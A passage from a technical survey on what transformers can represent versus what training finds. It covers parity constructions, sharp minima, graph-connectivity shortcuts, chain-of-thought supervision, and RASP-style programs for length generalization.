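Transformers can represent parity. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer with two layers and two heads per layer that computes parity for strings of any length.

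The network takes its output from an extra token at position 0. Let n be the number of tokens, including the extra one, and k the number of ones. A head in the first layer averages over all tokens to get k/n. At each position i, the MLP compares k/n with i/n and outputs 1/n if they are equal and 0 otherwise, so its output is nonzero only at position k.

The second layer then checks whether the marked position is odd or even. One head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even positions, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. For even n, the output is

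$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. The string 10110 has three ones and n = 6. With c = 1, the output is about 0.042, which the final sigmoid function turns into a probability of 51.1% that the number of ones is odd.

Chiang and Cholak ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no errors. But it gives the correct answer a probability barely above one half. At 999 bits, s is about 0.0000015, and the loss is only about a millionth of a bit lower than that of random guessing. A network can therefore classify every string correctly and still have a loss almost as high as that of guessing.

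Multiplying the output weight by a million would fix this at 999 bits, but not at every length. Layer normalization can fix it at every length by rescaling the tiny difference to a fixed size. In practice, though, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the loss rise toward one bit again as strings get longer.

The number format matters too, as it does for majority. The 16-bit format bfloat16 merges some neighbouring values of k/n once n exceeds 256, so the construction could fail for a reason unrelated to the proof.

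### One weight, slightly wrong

Chiang and Cholak also trained networks with the same layers, heads and position encodings as the construction. These did not learn parity, and neither did networks with many other settings.

To see why, they varied the constructed weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss oscillated so rapidly that it would be hard for gradient descent to return to the correct value after even a small change. This covers half of the second check, since they measured the loss around the solution but did not train from there.

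The construction shows where the oscillation comes from. If the weight is 1 + δ, the network looks for position k(1 + δ) instead of k. The MLP output at position i is then

$$\frac1n\max\bigl(0,\;1-|k(1+\delta)-i|\bigr).$$

Let t = kδ be the size of the shift. For t between 0 and 1, the shift splits the mark between positions k and k + 1. Because one of these positions is odd and the other is even, the split multiplies the final signal by 1 − 2t. The signal is zero when t is one half and has the wrong sign when t is 1.

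A random string of 1,000 bits has about 500 ones, so a weight of 1.001 instead of 1 removes nearly all of the signal, and a weight of 1.002 makes the network wrong on almost every string. At 1.004 the network is right again, because the mark has moved by two positions. The loss therefore rises and falls repeatedly as the weight moves away from 1, and gradient descent that starts a little way off has no steady slope to follow back. For a string with only five ones, the weight would have to reach 1.1 to remove the signal, so the construction is far less sensitive to errors in the weight on short strings.

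### Programs compiled into weights

Writing weights by hand is slow, but compilers can do it automatically. Tracr compiles programs in the RASP language into transformer weights. *ALTA* (2024) presents another language and compiler, and focuses on transformers whose layers all share the same weights. Its interpreter I runs a program P symbolically, and its compiler C produces weights with which the transformer T should give nearly the same output for every input x:

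$$T(x,\,C(P))\approx I(P,x).$$

This makes the first check more precise. If the interpreter gives a wrong answer, the program has a bug. If the interpreter is right and the compiled network is wrong, the problem is in the numbers or the architecture.

Compiled weights are less useful as a standard for judging trained weights. *ALTA* acknowledges that its compiler can produce only a small part of the weight space and has limited support for numerical computation. As with handwritten constructions, a mismatch between compiled and trained weights therefore doesn't show that training failed.

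Chiang and Cholak's work on a simpler task, outputting the first bit of a string, shows how a constructed network can differ from trained ones. In their construction, every position except that of the first bit contributes exactly zero, so some attention to the other positions does no harm. Trained networks are unlikely to have such exact zeros, because they start with random embeddings that the residual connections carry into every layer.

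They therefore analysed a one-layer network without the zeros. This network is right on every string only if the attention score for the first position exceeds the others by more than ln(n − 1), which is about 2.3 for strings of 10 bits and 6.9 for strings of 1,000. Training on short strings does not require the larger gap. In their experiments, networks trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000 bits, and the shorter the training strings, the less attention the first position received. Multiplying the attention scores by log n solved the problem.

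### Failing to memorize 256 strings

The parity networks of Altabaa and colleagues, which could not fit even their training data, failed the third check. Each input had at least eight raw bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network gave its answer at the last bit.

The largest training set had 65,536 examples and contained each of the 256 possible strings about 256 times. Over eight passes through the data, a network saw each string about 2,000 times. Even so, none of the networks, which had about three million weights each, memorized the 256 yes-or-no answers. Training accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across the five seeds.

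The transformers were certainly large enough to compute the parity of eight bits. A head that attends equally to all eight bits obtains k/8, where k is the number of ones, and a small MLP can map each of the nine possible values to the right answer. As Chiang and Cholak recount, David Rumelhart and colleagues showed in 1986 that a feedforward network can learn parity at a fixed length from random initial weights.

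Transformers can learn parity at lengths from 4 to 30. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trained two-layer transformers of width 128 to fit it at these lengths. They discarded runs that did not converge, so their results don't show how often training works.

| | Altabaa and colleagues | Hahn and Rofin |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,048 | 10,000 |
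| Strings per step | 256 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Attention | Earlier tokens only | All tokens |
| Position encoding | Rotary | Learned vector for each position |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |

Hahn and Rofin trained their networks on about 20 times as many strings. At length 25, the loss fell suddenly partway through training in the runs that converged. A run that ends before such a drop looks the same as one that would never learn. The eight-bit failure may therefore reflect a short training budget or a high learning rate, and the obvious next test is to train longer at a lower rate.

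Altabaa and colleagues trained networks that learned the parity of two or three hidden positions in a longer string, but at each string length of 64 bits or more, at most one of 25 runs succeeded.

### Average sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin offer a theory of why parity is hard to learn. It starts from the *average sensitivity* of a function f on strings of n bits, which is the expected number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped:

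$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i:\;f(x)\ne f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}.$$

Here x<sup>⊕i</sup> is the string x with its i-th bit flipped. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For majority, a flip changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal, and the average sensitivity is about √(2n/π).

Since averaging over n tokens reduces each bit's influence to around 1/n, a highly sensitive network has to magnify tiny differences, either with large weights or with layer normalization. Hahn and Rofin prove that

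$$C\cdot\mathbb E[B^2]\;\ge\;\frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac Hn,$$

where H is the number of heads, C grows with the size of the weights, and B measures how much layer normalization magnifies the vectors across all layers. For parity, the right-hand side grows with n, so longer strings require more magnification. For majority, it shrinks toward zero.

The same magnification also amplifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin measure this by adding a random change Δ of length ρ to the weights θ and averaging the squared change in the output:

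$$S_{\rho,n}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\bigl(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

They call this quantity the sharpness. For a network with L layers, a width d greater than 12L and outputs of ±1, they prove

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}S_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. On long enough strings, an arbitrarily small random change to the weights therefore greatly increases the error. For majority, the average sensitivity divided by n tends to zero, so the theorem does not imply such an increase.

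| Task | Average sensitivity | At n = 101 | Limit of as<sub>n</sub>/n | Measured rise in sharpness per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 101 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Majority | about √(2n/π) | 8.0 | 0 | 0.0018 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00006 |

The last column comes from networks that Hahn and Rofin trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, the sharpness for parity was already close to 1 at about 30 bits. During training, the sharpness rose steeply as the loss dropped to zero, which is consistent with the network entering a narrow minimum.

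Related work extends the pattern beyond Boolean functions. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a study by Vasudeva and colleagues in which lower sensitivity coincided with flatter minima and better robustness.

In the theorem, the strings grow first and only then does the change to the weights shrink, so at any fixed length a small enough change may do no harm. The theorem also describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not whether gradient descent reaches it, and it covers only transformers in which every token can attend to all the others.

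Altabaa and colleagues suspect that sensitivity comes closest to explaining their networks' failure on parity. That is plausible for long strings, but Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't apply at eight bits, and the networks Altabaa and colleagues trained could attend only to earlier tokens. Hahn and Rofin's networks learned parity at eight bits, so a poor training setup is the more likely cause.

### The globality barrier

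In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a different measure of how hard a task is to learn, called the *globality degree*. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with how often each token occurs in the whole input, give useful information about the answer. "Useful" means that the mutual information with the answer is at least 1/n<sup>c</sup> for some constant c.

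Their main example is a graph with 2n nodes that form either one ring or two rings of equal size. The network must decide whether two marked nodes are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A GPT-2-style model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps for every n of 7 or more, even though each step used 512 new examples.

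Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove the "only if" part for one variant of the ring task, in which each input contains either one ring or three. The proof assumes Gaussian initial weights and position vectors, no causal mask, and gradients averaged over the entire data distribution.

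The theorem covers networks of any polynomial size, including ones deep enough to represent a solution. It is therefore purely a limit on learning.

The barrier does not explain the failure on ordinary parity. The number of ones in a string determines its parity, so the globality degree is as low as it can be. The conjecture therefore implies that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on parity, which means the two theories disagree about the best-known hard task in the field. If a transformer cannot efficiently learn to do this on long strings, the positive half of the conjecture is wrong.

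The parity of a hidden subset of bits is different, because the total number of ones gives very little information about it. Abbe and colleagues expect a transformer to fail when the subset has about log n bits. Existing proofs, related to the statistical-query bounds for hidden permutations, show that families of such tasks are hard for noisy gradient descent. Position vectors that mark the relevant bits would probably make the task learnable, and a causal mask can help with functions that depend on the first few tokens.

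### Parity of three, four and five bits

Amiraslani and Gao tested parities of small subsets with the same attention mechanisms they used in their Match3 experiments. Each input was a string of 16 random bits. At every position far enough from the ends, the network had to output the parity of k bits at fixed offsets, all within three places of that position. Each network trained on 3,000 strings for 40 epochs, or fewer than 1,000 steps.

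The table shows mean test accuracy in percent for one layer of width 32, over three seeds. The three-bit score for standard attention comes from a separate set of runs.

| Mechanism | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Third-order | 100 | 96.4 | 84.7 |
| Both, added | 100 | 99.2 | 87.1 |
| Both, with MLP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every mechanism learned to compute the majority of the same bits perfectly, so standard attention could find the right positions. On five bits, standard attention at width 64 still failed with 12 layers, while third-order attention reached 100%.

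Choosing which triples to attend to mattered, as it did on Match3. When a plain average replaced the learned weights over pairs of partners, the version that adds both outputs scored only 49.5% on four bits.

These networks had four heads and no MLP after attention, so standard attention might have been unable to represent the task. For four bits, a small construction rules this out. It does not appear in the paper. The relevant bits lie at distances −3, −1, 1 and 3, and six of the eight coordinates in each head are enough to limit its attention to them. Let each head return the share of its attention that goes to ones:

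- Head A attends almost only to ones, if there are any.
- Head B attends equally to all four bits.
- Head C gives each one three times as much attention as each zero.
- Head D attends almost only to zeros, if there are any.

The classifier then computes 1 − 14A − 32B + 40C + 6D, which is positive when the number of ones is even and negative when it is odd:

| Number of ones | A | B | C | D | Output |
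|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Standard attention's failure on four bits was therefore a failure of training. The solution may be hard to find because all four heads have to work together and large terms have to cancel. Three heads could not get every string right, by the theorem on head complexity described earlier.

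By the same theorem, four heads without an MLP cannot compute the parity of five bits. But if the five bits are evenly spaced, one of them is at the position that outputs the answer. That position's query already contains the bit, so the heads only have to combine the other four, and the theorem may not apply.

Third-order attention is less constrained, because each term in its average depends on two bits instead of one. That may be why it trains better here, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

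### From the failure to its cause

A theory can correctly predict that a transformer will fail but be wrong about why. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories, four of which classify parity as hard. Three of those four are about what transformers can represent, and rest on star-free languages, the circuit class AC<sup>0</sup> and C-RASP, none of which can express parity at every length. But the trained networks failed at eight bits, where they could easily have represented it. C-RASP also describes only some of what transformers can do, so a transformer may be able to compute parity even though no C-RASP program can.

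Changing the training signal while keeping the same network and task can expose a learning failure. Altabaa and colleagues found that their networks could not learn to check whether an edge exists in a graph when trained on the final answer alone, but usually could when every edge had its own label. They concluded that the original failure was one of learning. However, they also moved the question in front of the list of edges, which made the task easier because a network that can attend only to earlier tokens could then compare each edge with the question as it processed the list.

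| What the experimenter sees | Likeliest cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The constructed weights give wrong answers | The architecture or number format doesn't match the proof | Parity in bfloat16 at more than 256 tokens |
| The constructed weights work, but training moves away from them | The training loss favours another solution | Linear sequences that always start with the vector (1, …, 1) |
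| The constructed weights work, but tiny changes ruin them | A very narrow minimum | Parity on long strings |
| Training accuracy is near chance on inputs the network could memorize | A failure of optimization, perhaps only a short run | Parity on eight bits |
| Accuracy differs widely between seeds and improves with more data | Training can find a solution, but not reliably | Binary addition in the tests by Altabaa and colleagues |
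| Accuracy is high at the training lengths and low beyond them | A solution that works only up to the training length | Reading the first bit of a string |
| A smaller network succeeds where a larger one that could copy it fails | A failure of optimization or overfitting | Standard attention on Match3 at width 128 |
| A theory predicts failure, but the network fails well below the sizes where the limit applies | The theory is right for the wrong reason | Star-free languages, AC<sup>0</sup> and C-RASP on eight-bit parity |
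| Accuracy drops at a length that grows with width as the lower bound predicts, for all seeds and training budgets | A limit of representation | None of the experiments on composition or Match3 so far |

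## Training data and supervision that lead to the constructed algorithm

When a network can represent a solution but training doesn't find it, experimenters can try to find out what was missing by changing the training data or supervision. They have removed examples that are too hard for the network, labelled more of each example, or shown the network the steps between question and answer. Each of these changes has made training succeed in cases where it had failed. The most complete explanation of why is for the task of graph connectivity.

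### Connectivity by multiplying matrices

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs. The models failed on pairs of chains and cliques, although two layers can implement a correct algorithm. The algorithm uses the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j or if i = j. Entry (i, j) of A<sup>k</sup> counts the k-step walks from i to j, where a step may stay in place, so it is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart.

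In the simplified "disentangled" transformer, the input h consists of the identity matrix I and A side by side, and a layer with weight matrix W computes

$$\text{Attn}(h)=\frac1n\,\text{ReLU}(h\,W\,h^\top)\,h .$$

The construction sets every W to the identity. Apart from the factor 1/n, the first layer then produces

$$h\,h^\top h=(I+A^2)\,[\,I,\;A\,]=[\,I+A^2,\;A+A^3\,].$$

The layer appends these blocks to its input, and the output stage adds all the blocks together. One layer therefore connects nodes up to three edges apart. On a chain of five nodes, it misses only the two end nodes, which are four edges apart. Each further layer turns a block A<sup>m</sup> into A<sup>3m</sup>, so L layers handle every graph whose diameter is at most 3<sup>L</sup>. (The diameter here is the largest distance between any two connected nodes.)

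### A graph on which the degree rule fails

Renumbering the nodes of a graph does not change which ones are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if nonnegative weights respect this symmetry in every layer, they can contain only two kinds of block, multiples of the identity and multiples of the all-ones matrix J. The identity blocks produce powers of the adjacency matrix A. The all-ones blocks produce the degree rule through products such as AJA, whose entry (i, j) is the number of neighbours of i times the number of neighbours of j.

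For example, an eight-node graph could consist of a triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3, another on nodes 4, 5 and 6, and an edge between nodes 7 and 8. If each node counts as its own neighbour, the triangle nodes have degree 3 and nodes 7 and 8 have degree 2.

| Pair | Connected | Product of degrees | Entry of A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| 7 and 8 | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | No | 9 | 0 |
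| 1 and 7 | No | 6 | 0 |

The degree rule gives the unconnected nodes 1 and 4 a higher score than the connected nodes 7 and 8, so no threshold works. No other rule based only on the two nodes' degrees works either, because the pairs 1–2 and 1–4 have the same degrees but different answers.

### Which graphs reward the shortcut

Let φ<sub>ij</sub> be the network's estimated probability that i and j are connected, and D<sub>ij</sub> the rate at which the score of that pair rises as the all-ones weights increase. For the loss that Ye and colleagues analyse, a small increase in those weights changes the total loss in proportion to

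$$\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}}D_{ij}\;-\sum_{\text{connected pairs}}\frac{1-\varphi_{ij}}{\varphi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}.$$

If the result is negative, gradient descent strengthens the shortcut. Early in training, the network underestimates most connected pairs, the second sum is large, and both the algorithm and the shortcut grow. In a one-layer network, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps.

After that, the outcome depends on the data. If all distances are within 3<sup>L</sup>, the algorithm can bring φ close to 1 for every connected pair, and the second sum becomes nearly zero. Disconnected graphs still contribute to the first sum, which pushes the shortcut's weights toward zero. But in a connected graph with a larger diameter, the algorithm gives the most distant pairs a score of zero. Only the shortcut can raise their scores, and a connected graph has no unconnected pairs to penalize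 it.

The formula also shows how a few distant pairs can have a large harmful effect. A connected pair with φ = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01 in the second sum, while one with φ = 0.01 has a weight of 99. If D is the same for all pairs, one such badly underestimated pair counts as much as 99 unconnected pairs.

The proof that training removes the shortcut assumes that the weights are nonnegative and already have the two-block form, and that the first sum outweighs the second on average. It therefore explains which way the data push training but doesn't guarantee that filtered data will always produce the algorithm.

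### Training only on graphs within reach

Ye and colleagues tested the idea by filtering the training graphs. They trained a one-layer network, which has a diameter limit of 3, on random graphs with eight nodes. With all graphs included, its weights became a mixture of the algorithm and the shortcut. When they kept only graphs of diameter 3 or less, the algorithm's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100%.

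A stricter filter gave worse results. Networks trained on graphs of diameter at most 2 handled the shorter of two sets of test chains but not the longer ones. Networks whose training data also included graphs of diameter 4 did poorly on both sets. The best training set included graphs up to the limit and none beyond it. With a small proportion of graphs beyond the limit, the networks still got every pair right on the test chains as long as the algorithm's share stayed above roughly 90%.

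The filter also worked on standard two-layer transformers of width 512, trained for a million steps on a billion 20-node graphs, each used only once. The network trained on unfiltered graphs failed on two ten-node chains, while the one trained only on graphs of diameter 9 or less generalized to them and also did better on the two cliques.

The filter removes graphs that contain a connected pair more than nine edges apart, which are at most 18% of random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08. This is a new estimate, based on the expected number of shortest paths with ten edges. About 98% of the graphs have at least one isolated node, so the proof's clearest case, a connected graph beyond the limit, is rare in this training set. Most of the graphs that the filter removes would both encourage and discourage the shortcut, and the large weight on underestimated pairs may determine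 the net effect.

The limit can't be the whole explanation. A three-layer network can reach distance 27, and no graph with 20 nodes has a diameter above 19, so the training graphs never exceed the network's limit. Yet adding layers did not help in the original experiments. Ye and colleagues point out that training also needs graphs whose diameter equals the limit, and 20-node graphs are too small to provide these for three layers. The lack of such graphs could explain a failure on long chains, but it doesn't explain well a failure on cliques, where every connected pair is one edge apart.

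Connectivity data can also contain too few useful pairs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that accuracy on grid graphs approached 100% as the grids grew, and attributes this to the larger number of training pairs. Graphs made of disconnected chains did not provide enough training data.

### A label for every edge

The networks of Altabaa and colleagues learned to check whether a graph contains a particular edge only when every edge in the list had a label showing whether it was the queried edge. With these labels, the same four-layer architecture solved the task at every size up to 256 nodes except 128, where the best run had a normalized accuracy of 87%, below the 90% threshold. It needed 4,096 examples for graphs of up to 32 nodes and 16,384 for graphs of 64 or 256.

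Everything in the labels can be worked out from the input, but the labels change where the training signal arrives. A graph with 256 edges takes up 772 tokens, so while attention is still nearly uniform, the matching edge contributes very little to the final answer. A label on the edge trains the comparison directly.

The labels also greatly increase supervision. At 256 nodes, 16,384 examples provide about 4.2 million labels, compared with 65,536 in the largest training set that had only final answers. Most of the extra labels are easy negatives, because at most one edge per example matches.

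Altabaa and colleagues labelled the edges and also moved the question in front of them, so either change, or both together, could explain the success. One control would put the question first but label only the final answer. If that succeeded, the order of the input would be enough, and the extra labels might only reduce the amount of training data needed. The opposite control, with labelled edges and the question last, makes no sense in a network that attends only to earlier tokens, because the network would have to label each edge before seeing the question.

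### Showing the steps of a parity computation

*Chain-of-thought supervision* trains a network on the intermediate steps as well as the answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) applies it to computing the parity of k out of d input bits when the network isn't told which k bits matter. This is hard to learn from answers alone because a guess that gets only some of the k bits right predicts the answer no better than chance.

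With bits written as 1 and −1, parity is a product, which the transformer computes in pairs. For four hidden bits with values 1, −1, −1 and −1, the first pair gives −1, the second gives 1, and the product of those is the answer, −1. At each step, one attention head averages the two tokens to be multiplied, and a fixed function f turns the average into their product, since f(0) = −1 and f(1) = f(−1) = 1. Training only has to find which two tokens to attend to at each step.

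Labelling the intermediate steps makes it easy to learn which two earlier tokens each step combines. Let x<sub>m</sub> be the label of a step and x<sub>a</sub> and x<sub>b</sub> two earlier tokens. If they are the right pair, the product x<sub>m</sub>x<sub>a</sub>x<sub>b</sub> is 1 in every example. For any other pair it averages to zero, with a random error of about 0.003 for 100,000 examples. The gradient contains these averages, so it points towards the right pair from the start. Kim and Suzuki prove that a single large gradient update is enough with *teacher forcing*, in which the network receives the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one.

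For 32 hidden bits out of 64, there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible sets of bits. With labelled steps, training instead faces 31 separate choices, each among at most 4,371 pairs. Kim and Suzuki compared four ways of training on this problem, each with 100,000 strings:

| Training method | Labels on the steps | Correct earlier steps supplied | Learned parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | No | No |
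| Chain of thought | Yes | No | No |
| Chain of thought with teacher forcing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of thought with consistency checks | Yes | No | Yes |

Labelled steps were not enough by themselves. In the second method, the network built each step on its own earlier outputs, which were wrong at first, so errors accumulated. The consistency checks run the network on extra unlabelled strings and set the later outputs to zero if part of the computation gives −1 for almost all of them, as it does under uniform attention. The network then learns one level at a time, much as it does in k-fold composition when it trains on short chains before long ones.

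The proven gap between training with and without intermediate steps is smaller than the experiments suggest. With polynomially many examples, the theorem shows only that training on answers alone cannot succeed within a certain polynomial number of training steps, and it assumes that errors in the gradient can be adversarial. The gap becomes exponential only when the number of examples is also exponential.

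### How many examples the steps save

Intermediate steps can also reduce the number of examples that any learner needs. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by asking how quickly the labelled steps expose a wrong rule. Consider all the rules whose final answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each one, take the probability that its steps and its answer both agree with the true rule on a random input. If p is the highest of these probabilities, the information per example is

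$$r(\varepsilon)=-\ln p .$$

If a wrong rule matches the steps and answer of a random example with probability p, it matches all N examples with probability p<sup>N</sup>. With a finite set H of possible rules, about ln|H|/r(ε) examples are enough, where r(ε) is the smallest value of −ln p among rules with an error rate above ε. Training on answers alone gives a bound of about ln|H|/ε. For example, if every rule with more than 1% wrong answers also makes a mistake in its steps on at least half of all inputs, then r is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and training on the steps reduces the required number of examples by a factor of about 69.

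For parity, the same measure shows no saving. Suppose a rule has one wrong bit among the hidden 32. Its steps and its final answer are both wrong exactly when the wrong bit differs from the right one, so the steps reveal the error no sooner than the answer does. (This calculation is not in either paper.) Even without steps, 80 random examples almost certainly leave only one possible set of hidden bits. The network that saw only final answers had more than enough information with 100,000 examples, but it still failed. The steps gave gradient descent a way to use that information.

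### Rewarding only the final answer

Transformers can sometimes learn the intermediate steps of a solution without being shown them in training. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a one-layer transformer the edges of two separate chains and a starting node. The transformer writes one node at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward if that chain contains the starting node.

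The network can earn a high reward either by following the right chain directly or by wandering back and forth along it until it happens to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, without softmax, training leads to the direct route as long as enough examples start near the end of a chain. The network then also follows chains longer than those in its training data. Without such easy examples, its behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

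Easy examples matter because a network that often takes wrong steps almost never reaches the reward on a long route, which leaves training very little to reinforce. A network that takes the right step with probability 0.3 completes a two-step route 9% of the time, but a twenty-step route only about three times in a hundred billion. Easy examples reward the basic step, and long routes only repeat that step. The untrained network still needs some slight competence for training to build on.

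### Whether the help gives away the answer

Labels for the steps of a parity computation specify which bits the network should combine. The network then reproduces an algorithm the experimenter already knew, so its success is no evidence that training can produce algorithms without such labels.

It is still good evidence about why the network failed when trained only on final answers. That network had the same trainable attention weights and applied its layer 31 times in a row, so it could represent the same solution, and only the training signal differed. In the proof by Huang and colleagues that a transformer learns multi-step gradient descent, writing out intermediate estimates also changed what the one-layer network could compute, so the proof doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal. Without those estimates, the network's best possible solution is a single gradient step.

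The amount of help also varies. Teacher forcing supplies nearly the whole algorithm. The diameter filter adds no labels, but whoever applies it must already be able to solve connectivity and know the network's limit. Rewarding the final answer provides the least help, but the experimenter must still provide enough easy starting points.

Two further experiments would show what the help contributes. The first gives the network the same amount of help but with the wrong content, such as labelled products of bits outside the hidden set. If the network still learned the algorithm, the content of the steps would not be what it had been missing. The second withdraws the help once the network has learned the algorithm and continues training on the original data. If the algorithm survives, ordinary training can maintain a solution that it could not find. For connectivity, the theory predicts that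 the shortcut will return if enough of the graphs are beyond the limit.

### Data that nobody selected

Nobody checks whether the problems in web text require more steps than a network's depth allows. A large training set will therefore contain many problems, with answers, that the network cannot solve in a single pass. The connectivity results suggest that training on these examples favors any shortcut that predicts the answers, even if the network could have learned an algorithm for the easier cases. High accuracy on more data of the same kind would not reveal that the network had learned a shortcut.

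Unselected data also contain some of the help that experimenters add on purpose, including many easy problems and many texts that spell out their steps. Altabaa and colleagues found that at least one of five pretrained language models could check for an edge in graphs with 128 nodes without intermediate reasoning, although the small networks they trained had not learned to do so from final answers. Broad training data may explain the difference, but the language models were also far larger.

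For connectivity, an experimenter can calculate which graphs are too hard for the algorithm. For most problems in ordinary text, nobody knows which algorithm a network would use, so nobody can tell which examples are too hard or how many of them the network can tolerate. Testing the trained model is more practical, using problems like the two triangles, which the algorithm can solve but the likely shortcut gets wrong.

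## How well expressivity theories predict what training finds

According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a central challenge for the field is to relate expressivity results to the behaviour of trained models. One proposal is that training tends to find constructions that are short when written in a suitable programming language. If so, a theorist could predict what a transformer will learn without training one.

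### Short programs and longer inputs

RASP is a programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A *select* operation compares pairs of positions, as attention does, and an *aggregate* operation averages the values at the selected positions. Elementwise operations correspond to the MLP. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Some RASP programs use operations that a network would struggle to learn, such as arbitrary arithmetic on positions. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues therefore defined a smaller language, RASP-L, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). Its numbers are eight-bit integers. Its programs can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but they cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as dividing one by two. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with near-perfect in-distribution accuracy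 will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data.

One of their tasks is counting. Given 2 and 5, for example, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this by starting at the first endpoint and adding one to the latest number until it reaches the second. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 150. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all, presumably because a shortcut then fitted the data.

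Sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols also have short programs, and networks generalized on all three. Zhou and colleagues found no simple programs for copying with repeats, addition or parity. On addition and parity, networks did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

Changing the format of a task gave stronger evidence, because the underlying problem stayed the same. When two numbers are added, carries move from the last digit to the first, but a network normally writes the first digit first. Writing the sum backwards, with labels that help the network find matching digits, makes the program for addition much shorter. Most runs trained this way on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. Runs with the same labels but the usual digit order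 failed on those carries. Writing out the running parity similarly helped networks compute parity. A scratchpad that no short program can produce made it harder for them to find the most common symbol in a sequence.

The conjecture is hard to refute because "short" has no fixed meaning. Addition in the usual order has a RASP-L program, but it is long, and networks still learned to generalize on this task when the training data included more long carries. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained weights resemble weights that would implement the program.

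### Checking brackets by counting

C-RASP has a precise definition, so theorists can prove that a task has no C-RASP program. Programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy some condition. They can add, subtract and compare these counts and combine the results with "and" and "not".

A string of brackets of one type is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening brackets. A program can check this with three counts. The table shows their values at each position of the string "( ) ) (".

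| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| O | Opening brackets so far | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| C | Closing brackets so far | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| V | 1 if C is greater than O | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| N | Positions so far where V is 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Accept | 1 if O = C and N = 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The final value is 0, so the program rejects the string. O and C are equal at the end, but N records that there were too many closing brackets at the third position.

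The program compiles into two transformer layers. In the first, a head with zero queries and keys averages over all positions up to i and returns O/i and C/i. C/i − O/i has the same sign as C − O, so the MLP can compute V. A head in the second layer averages V to get N/i, and the MLP checks the two conditions for acceptance. The same weights work at every length if the MLP can detect a difference as small as 1/i, for example with a step function.

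C-RASP also has versions with positional information. A *local* relation lets a program look a fixed distance back, such as at the previous token, and a *periodic* relation marks positions at a regular interval, such as every second position.

### A guarantee for an idealized learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of part of the RASP-L conjecture. Its learner receives the correct answers for all inputs up to length n/2. It then picks a transformer with a context length of n tokens that fits those answers exactly and has almost the lowest possible complexity score. The score is the sum of the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for position-based attention to distant tokens.

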